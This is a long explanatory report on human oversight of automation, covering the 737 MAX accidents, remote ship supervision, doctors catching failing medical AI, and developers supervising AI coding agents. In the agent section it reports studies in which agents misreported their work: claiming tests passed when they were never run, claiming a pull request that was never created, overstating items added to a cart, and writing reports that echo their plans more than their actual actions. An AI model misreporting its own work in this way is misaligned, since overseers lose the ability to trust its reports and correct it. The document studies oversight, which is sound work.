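Pilots of the 737 MAX had too little information. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, told the Senate that the aircraft is a derivative of an earlier 737. Its larger engines did not fit under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

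Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like older 737s, partly because retraining pilots is expensive, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without alerting the pilots.

Skraaning and colleagues report that the flight crew manual and the training for the new model both left out MCAS. This was deliberate, as emails between the system's developers and the US aviation regulator include calls to remove it from both. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In its final report, the US House Transportation Committee also criticises the decision to remove references to MCAS, and the system's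 dependence on a single sensor.

In October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610. Before MCAS activated, the captain's control column was already shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The alert that should have shown that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed was not working, a defect that has its own chapter in the committee's report.

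The pilots could raise the nose again with switches on the control column, but MCAS could restart five seconds after they released the switches. They could also disable MCAS with two cut-out switches, which turned off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser, and then move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. The captain used the control column switches more than 20 times, but neither pilot used the cut-out switches, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

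Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. They had not heard of MCAS either, but with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely. A crew could therefore intervene successfully without knowing about MCAS, but knowing about it would have given the later crew a likely explanation for the repeated movements and a reason to stop correcting them one at a time.

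They also had less time than Boeing had assumed. According to the committee, Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots responding within about four seconds. Yet in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic.

The second crash shows why disclosure may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent operators a notice setting out what pilots should do if MCAS activated by mistake (Hamilton, 2022, *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX*). In March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and MCAS pushed its nose down too. These pilots did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They switched the electric system back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

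Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022), in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, call the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". That description fits the first crash better than the second, in which the pilots had been warned but could not make the intervention work. Endsley, a human factors researcher, told Congress that people have long blamed pilots for accidents, and that this does nothing to fix the design flaws behind them.

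Boeing needed to show pilots both what MCAS was doing and how the two sensors' readings compared. Skraaning argues that MCAS worked as its designers intended and failed because of unreliable input, whereas the committee found that it did not meet its own design requirements. On either view, a message explaining that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle was too steep would have repeated the sensor's error, though pilots would at least have known which system to switch off. To see that the system was wrong, they also needed to compare the faulty sensor with the working one, which the broken alert should have let them do.

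Skraaning and colleagues allow that some automation may be hidden from the operator. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects skids and saves thousands of lives, and there seems little reason to explain each correction to the driver. They suggest that MCAS might have been safe as a hidden function if it had required several sensors to agree. Whether to hide a function therefore depends on how it fails. If its failure would require the operator to act within seconds, the operator needs to know beforehand that it exists and how to stop it.

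### Supervising ships from the shore

Supervisors of autonomous ships may have more time, but they will often be far away. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of such ships. An operator on shore may steer the ship (remote control) or watch and intervene only when necessary (remote supervision).

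Zhang and colleagues distinguish two supervisory roles. A backup operator assesses the ship's situation and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits for the system to ask for help. This resembles the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 driving, so knowing what the ship might miss is again more useful to the backup operator.

Suppose two ships are three nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots, so they will meet in nine minutes. If the autonomous ship must start turning four minutes before that, its operator has five minutes to notice the danger, understand it and send a command. That is far longer than the three seconds on the Swedish test track. But an operator who supervises several ships, and has not looked at this one for an hour, must first find out what is around it and where it is heading. A display of the ship's planned course and the vessels it has detected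 could save much of that time. An independent radar picture could also show the operator whether the ship had missed a vessel.

The earlier ship-collision experiments used students and a simplified task. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. This is closer to the real work, because navigators already know the traffic rules and can judge whether a planned manoeuvre makes sense. But interpreting a plan is only the first part of supervising it, and an operator who fully understands a dangerous plan may still fail to reject it.

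According to Zhang and colleagues, many unsafe actions by operators occur during handovers and emergencies. They propose displays that estimate the operator's state and adjust what to explain and when. The idea is worth taking seriously because extra information had drawbacks for busy pilots in the Army study. However, estimating an operator's state is difficult. The Army researchers used a workload model instead of physiological signals, which they considered too noisy to guide automation reliably. An adaptive display that misjudged an operator's workload could hide a warning when they needed it.

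Experience seems to improve when operators intervene as well as how often. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 articles on supervising automated systems. One was a 2018 study of remote ship monitoring by Man and colleagues, which found that skilled operators were better at delaying unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies when several alarms sounded. Each needless takeover uses attention that another ship might need, even though responding to every alarm may make a novice look more vigilant.

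Saghafian and colleagues also distinguish understanding a system from being able to change what it does. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had identified which system to disconnect, but could not move the stabiliser by hand afterwards. A shore operator could face a similar problem if the connection to a ship failed just as its automation made a mistake. A better explanation on the screen would not help unless the ship could also slow down or stop safely by itself.

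## Do doctors override a medical AI that is failing?

A doctor can usually override a diagnostic AI simply by recording a different answer, but first has to suspect that the AI is wrong. In a recent German experiment, most participants did not notice that their AI was failing, even though by the end its answers were all wrong. Intensive care doctors did much better on a simulated ward, where the bad advice was extreme.

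### An AI that got steadily worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Only 11 were experienced doctors. Another 19 were doctors in their first years of practice and 18 were final-year medical students, though the researchers call all 48 physicians. An AI gave its own verdict on each recording, and the researchers edited its answers so that it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

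Before they started, all participants read that the AI had been right 96 per cent of the time in validation. It had caught 97 per cent of abnormal heart sounds and correctly identified 89 per cent of normal ones. They also read that its training data came from 1,500 people aged 21 or under. The accuracy figures were realistic for such a system, but they soon no longer matched the performance of the AI that participants were using.

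Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first and could then revise their answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In the last block, the graphs on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, which gave everyone an extra clue that something was wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants correctly rejected 58 per cent of its answers and accepted the other 42 per cent. The sounds had not become harder. Among participants who gave an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, the accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same throughout. In the last three blocks, those first answers were more accurate than the answers participants gave with the AI, so some people gave up right answers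 because the AI disagreed.

Deciding first did not prevent this. In the last block, the group that decided first scored 52 per cent and the other group scored 65 per cent. That gap could be chance, since a rough calculation from the averages and spreads puts the effect of deciding first between a loss of 27 percentage points and a gain of 2. Deciding first may not do harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

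Participants also overrode the AI when it was right. In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants were right about eight times, so they must have rejected one or two of its nine right answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the doctor and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the doctor alone. Participants missed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

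### Why so few people noticed

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

A doctor in this position sees only disagreements with the AI, not its errors. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, they will disagree on about 2 recordings in 10. If its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, they will disagree on about 4 in 10, and if it falls to zero, on 8 in 10. A rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance, and even from a rise to 8 the doctor could not tell which of them had got worse.

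Participants seem to have blamed themselves as well as the AI. On five-point scales, their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, and their confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Operators tend to weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves, as in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, so if both fall by the same amount, they have no new reason to take over. The comparison is loose because the two questions measured different things, but participants who decided first became less confident in their initial answers without becoming less accurate.

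Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the 96 per cent figure made people doubt their own hearing rather than the AI. Their experiment cannot test this, because everybody saw the figure. It does illustrate a weakness of any accuracy figure given in advance, which only describes how the system performed when it was tested.

The experiment is a harsh and somewhat artificial test. Real systems rarely go from nearly perfect to always wrong within 40 cases, although a slower decline might be even harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed, and the mismatched graphs make it impossible to say what caused the result in the last block. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Few were heart specialists, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as moderate. The study found no effect of experience, but with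 only 11 experienced doctors it could have missed one.

### Wrong advice in earlier studies

Doctors had trouble rejecting wrong advice from computers long before today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. It also cites a 2003 study in which physicians read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They were more accurate with correct advice than with none, but far less accurate when the advice was wrong.

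Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice about chest X-rays, telling some it came from an AI and others it came from a human expert. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate whichever source they were told. People may therefore defer to confident advice in general, and a remedy aimed only at trust in machines could miss much of the problem.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. Clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases that included chest X-rays, and a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Explanations that marked which parts of the image had influenced the model did not restore the lost accuracy. Explanations had not helped people catch errors in the beer-review or apartment-price studies either.

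### Doctors who stopped dangerous doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more encouraging result. In the study, 38 intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI then recommended its own doses. The doctor could revise the prescription, and also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

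The researchers had written the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were dangerously high or low. One would have sharply increased the dose of the blood pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised.

| | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
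| Average number of times the doctor's gaze settled on the AI's screen | 700 | 960 |

According to the paper's summary, doctors rejected 92 per cent of unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of safe ones. The first figure counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose, but the second does not. Excluding those cases lowers the first figure to 83 per cent, which is a fairer comparison with the 29 per cent.

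That is still a high correct rejection rate, though the doctors also rejected many safe recommendations. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis and the doctors' own prescriptions varied widely. But a third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only one in a hundred were, and doctors behaved the same way, they would reject about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one. This would matter mainly if the AI's doses were better than the doctors' own.

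The most likely reason these doctors did so much better than the people listening to heart sounds is that they could see how wrong the advice was. They had just chosen a dose themselves, and the AI's was far from it. With heart sounds, every disagreement looks the same, because one answer is "normal" and the other is "abnormal". The intensive care doctors had also heard that the AI had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on new patients. This may have made them warier, but again everyone heard it, so we can't tell from this study whether it did.

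The doctors do not seem to have noticed the AI's errors through its explanations. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking worked looked at the explanations about as much when the advice was unsafe as when it was safe. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often when the advice was unsafe.

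After one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried three times to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors who had stopped the dose gave in and let it through. But the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which on a real ward would have given somebody else a chance to catch the mistake. Juniors asked for one in 70 per cent of cases and seniors in 28 per cent. The doctors in the study were under no time pressure and had no other patients waiting.

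Doctors would have found a subtler error harder to catch, especially one they were inclined to make themselves. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an AI and a clinician are a useful check on each other only if they fail on different cases. Suppose that out of 100 brain bleeds, a radiologist misses 20 and an AI misses 10. If their failures are unrelated, they will miss about 2 of the same bleeds. If the AI misses only bleeds that the radiologist also misses, they will have 10 misses in common, and the radiologist cannot correct any of the AI's misses. Hospitals cannot tell from average accuracy which situation they are in, so the paper proposes that they audit the overlap.

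### Suspecting an error and letting it stand

Recognising an error is not enough to protect patients. In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for a clinician's judgement to do so: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene.

The people in the heart-sound experiment had three of these. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they gave the final answer and could change it. But they didn't know that the AI was failing. On a busy ward, the first thing doctors lack may be time. Abulibdeh et al. (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that clinicians work under constraints that rule out any serious questioning of an AI's outputs.

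A doctor with the authority to overrule an AI can still face legal consequences for doing so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on an experiment with mock jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and 72.9 per cent of jurors sided with the patient. In another, about a missed lung cancer, 78.7 per cent did. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had missed the problem too. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, calls the difference an "AI penalty" (Brown University, 2025).

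The penalty can distort the threshold for dismissing an AI's flag. Suppose that missing a real bleed does ten times as much harm as a needless follow-up scan. A radiologist should then dismiss a flag only if the chance that it is false exceeds 10/11, or 91 per cent. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem twice as bad to the radiologist, the threshold rises to 20/21, or 95 per cent. The radiologist will then order scans for flags that are, say, 93 per cent likely to be false, which will worry patients and cost them money. But a radiologist who goes along with an AI that has missed something can expect more lenient jurors, and so has less to gain from catching its misses.

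Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the penalty for overriding it. Disclosing error rates can therefore make overrides easier to defend, even if it doesn't help doctors decide when to override.

A second reading can also help doctors in court. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had looked at the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53 per cent when they had also read it before seeing the AI's result. This is much the same procedure as deciding first in the heart-sound experiment, where it did not improve accuracy. A hospital that adopted it could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk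 without making patients any safer from the AI's mistakes.

Jurors may not penalise every disagreement with an AI equally. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. An AI had recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

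| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Non-standard dose, as AI advised | Non-standard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

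Tacconelli and colleagues stress that when the AI recommended a non-standard dose, people judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. But a doctor who rejects such advice also gives the standard dose, which counts in their favour. When the dose was the same, American adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient got. The German groups showed a clear difference for only one of the two doses. The penalty is modest, since all the averages were above the middle of the scale, and it comes from a single invented case. The study also covers only decisions that ended badly. Overrides that save patients rarely end up in court, so they do little to offset the legal risk.

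*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists. Of these, 21 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 20 said its frequent false alarms made them second-guess themselves. Only 4 said they looked less carefully once the AI had found nothing, but people may not notice this in themselves. Neither the survey nor the mock trials show that fear of being sued has led a doctor to accept an output they believed was wrong.

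A doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation as well as for rejecting a right one, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

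Such records could also reveal a failing AI that no single doctor would notice. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed than doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. If the AI's accuracy fell from 96 to 60 per cent, the doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time would see about two more disagreements than before over ten recordings, and may not find that unusual. Across 50 such doctors and 500 recordings, disagreements would rise from about 112 to 220, too large an increase to be chance. But the doctors would have to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, since some of them would otherwise switch to the AI's answer and their disagreement would go unrecorded.

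## What do people supervising AI agents see, and when do they step in?

People supervising AI agents mostly see text the agent has written about its own work. In the one product with published figures, as people gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps and interrupt the agent more often. It is unclear whether they catch more of its mistakes.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands, editing files or using a web browser. When a developer asks a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex to fix a bug, the agent searches the code, changes some files, perhaps runs tests, and writes a summary. One request can lead to dozens of actions that the developer didn't individually choose.

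In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu describe four ways in which developers supervise agents:

- They set limits and give instructions before the work starts.
- They agree a plan with the agent.
- They watch it work and stop it if necessary.
- They review the finished work and correct it.

What supervisors see depends on where they review an agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command. For example, the plan might say "delete the old test files" while the command names the wrong folder. Yet Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) report in *Waypoint* that developers rarely watch agents in real time. Many therefore depend on the plan beforehand and the summary afterwards.

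### What the agent's report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work appears in its final message. They used 5,851 recorded sessions, containing 355,942 actions, in which developers worked on their own projects with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The software around the agent logged each action automatically, so the agent did not write the log.

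A language model split each final report into separate claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one logged action by looking for the file or command named in the claim. If that failed, they asked the model to find a match. On average, reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the logged actions.

The researchers also gave only the report to a model, rather than to human readers, and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored this list with F1, which here equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the list and the log, so a perfect list scores 1. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

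Both figures partly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7 per cent of 59 actions and score at most 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13. A supervisor does not need to hear about every file the agent opened, and the study did not weight actions by importance. Leaving out a command that permanently deletes files is worse than leaving out fifty searches, but it counted as only one omission.

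The claims in the agents' reports may matter more than the omissions. About a third of the claims described a result rather than an action. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but no command in the log would have created one.

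A person checked 99 claims from agents' reports against the logs and found support for 36. The sample contained only claims that simple matching could not find in the logs, so it does not show how often reports are false. A model accepted 66 of the same claims, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts on the rest. A supervisor who asks a second AI to check the first one's report may also get too favourable an answer.

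### When the agent departs from its plan

In 2,646 sessions, the agent had also stated a plan that the researchers could compare with the log. They measured the gap between the two as the share of planned steps that were missing from the log or out of order. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests, the gap is one third. The average gap was 36 per cent.

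The size of the gap did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. The odds ratio was 1.00 (no difference), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take this as good evidence that there is no effect, although the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

Departing from a plan is often sensible, since the agent may find something in the code that makes the plan unworkable. But developers may also have left harmful departures uncorrected because they missed them. The study's data cannot show which explanation is right, because they cover what people changed and not what was wrong. The reports also gave developers little warning, leaving out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's work than in other sessions.

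The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (correlation 0.55), which would make departures harder to notice. The correlation probably overstates how far agents rewrite what happened to fit their plans, because part of it is arithmetic. When the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report cannot resemble the plan more closely than it resembles the log.

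### Calibration when the system writes the evidence

Lee and See assume in their account of trust that operators learn about a system from displays that somebody designed. An AI agent instead describes its own work, and its description can repeat the mistakes in that work, as the vehicle recommender's graphs did.

Suppose an agent does 80 of 100 tasks correctly and reports success on all 80, as well as on 15 of the 20 it got wrong. After a report of success, the chance that the work is right is 80/95, or 84 per cent, barely higher than the 80 per cent the supervisor started with. Now suppose the log shows a successful test run for 76 of the correct tasks and 2 of the incorrect ones. Seeing that entry raises the chance to 76/78, or 97 per cent. If the supervisor should step in whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10 per cent, they can accept the work when the log shows a successful test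 run, but not on the report alone.

The wording of an agent's report doesn't help supervisors much either. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that people say "I don't know" or ask a colleague when a task is beyond their knowledge, whereas AI systems write in much the same fluent style whether or not they have good grounds for their claims. An experienced manager who can hear when an employee is unsure may therefore not be able to tell when an agent is unsure.

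People may also believe an agent's account even when better evidence is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. When one participant was ordering pizza and side dishes, the agent reported adding three items to the cart. The participant believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

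### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that users eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can also let the agent carry on without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users let the agent approve its own actions more often, but also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40 per cent. People with around 10 sessions interrupt 5 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), while more experienced users interrupt about 9 per cent.

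Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users target their oversight better. However, someone who approves every step can refuse a bad action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Interruptions might therefore rise simply because experienced users have given up the chance to refuse actions beforehand. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

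People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. A model classified these reasons. The published figures do not show whether the mix changes with experience.

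None of these figures is a correct rejection rate. To find out whether oversight improves with experience, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong.

Data on code review give more reason for concern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval rates fell for human-written code in the same projects while this happened. Reviews also took much longer to arrive, which suggests a growing workload.

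This looks like declining scrutiny, but the paper does not show that more bugs got through. Reviewers may have learned which kinds of agent-written code they could safely approve. A drop in comments is also weaker evidence of declining scrutiny than a drop in errors caught would be, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to write.

### Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

Approving a plan takes less effort than approving every action and happens early enough to prevent mistakes, but it works only if people can recognise a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent's plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both,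 and some neither.

Participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87 per cent of both the correct and the flawed ones. These figures overstate their mistake, because a flawed plan could still work. With no human involvement, the agent completed one task with a flawed plan correctly 78 per cent of the time. But the plan for exchanging currency never worked without editing, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. At least 80 per cent of these participants still trusted it.

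The table shows how often the agent completed three of the tasks correctly, and the average for all six.

| Task | No involvement | Approve or change steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

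Editing the plan fixed a few of the currency exchanges but made some of the alarms worse. Changing steps helped with the trip, where the agent tended to pick an unsuitable itinerary after a correct plan. On average, no kind of involvement made a reliable difference, and none improved the calibration of trust overall. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. Better agents produce fewer flawed plans, so people have less to fix and are more likely to be editing a plan that was already good, but the remaining flaws may also be harder to see.

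In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people's success at correcting such actions once they became visible did not improve as much. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they recognised a moment as risky, and that having the controls to do so was not enough.

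### Better plans and better summaries

Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes an agent's plans easier to question. It marks each assumption and the evidence for it, shows which alternatives the agent rejected, and lists tests that the finished work must pass. Developers can comment on any part. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmarking program, one with this tool and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex.

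Participants spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising plans with the tool, compared with 8.2 without it. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with the tool and 6 times without it, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times compared with 7. They also trusted the tool more than the ordinary mode (3.8 compared with 3.3 on a five-point scale) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unsupervised. However, they did not score significantly higher on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

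The extra trust may have been justified. When the researchers had agents carry out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added with the tool, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. But the tool also gave the agents different instructions for carrying out and checking the work, so the difference can't be attributed to better review alone.

All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents produced without a plan, so a careful reviewer had no failures on those tests to prevent. But the tests missed some problems. One implementation from the ordinary mode passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

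Better summaries of finished work have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster than with the standard display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the team's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. A test this small might not have detected a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence resembles the effect of explanations in several earlier experiments.

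### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of AI agents makes them hard to supervise. Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging whether each step is safe, and agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Frequent approval requests then train people to click without thinking. One developer interviewed by Felder and colleagues described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan.

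Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use makes this worse because people lose the critical thinking needed to check an agent, an extension of Bainbridge's point about fading skills. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skills at all. Developers also adopt shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Finally, approvals could create a feedback loop. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, tired supervisors will reward summaries that are confident and easy to skim. Supervisors will then scrutinize those summaries even less, making their next approvals less informative.

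The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Much of the evidence that skills decline comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues do not cite a study that tracks how well the same people catch an agent's errors over months of use, and they present the feedback loop as a risk, not an observed effect.

Anthropic argues that people supervising a capable agent need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching human checks to how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable.

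In the coding sessions, only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A supervisor who had to approve only these would get about one request every five sessions. The pattern covered only a few kinds of command, so a sensible list would be longer, but the supervisor would still have far more time for each decision than if every step needed approval.

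Supervisors who monitor selectively also need signals for when to look, and agents provide some of these themselves. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. But an agent has no reason to stop if it doesn't realise that it has misunderstood the task. In the nuclear simulator, operators whose automation paused when it detected a problem became worse at finding problems themselves.

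Knowing an agent's weaknesses could help people decide where to look, but effective oversight takes more than that. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to a Social Science Research Council summary, they found that people overseeing a system need to know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have real control over it, and intervene in time.

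Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need judgement, so the two sides disagree less about approvals than about whether people who seldom step in will remain able to do so. They suggest remedies including regular work without AI, breaks, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them. This would measure the rate of correct rejections, which the usage figures lack. Testing new and experienced users on the same errors would show whether experience makes people's checks better targeted or just less frequent.

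## What must operators be told by law?

The rules for high-risk AI, cars and weapons are mostly written on the assumption that people who know a system's limits will step in when they should. They require companies or armed forces to supply information, and sometimes to train people, but they seldom require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors those people catch.

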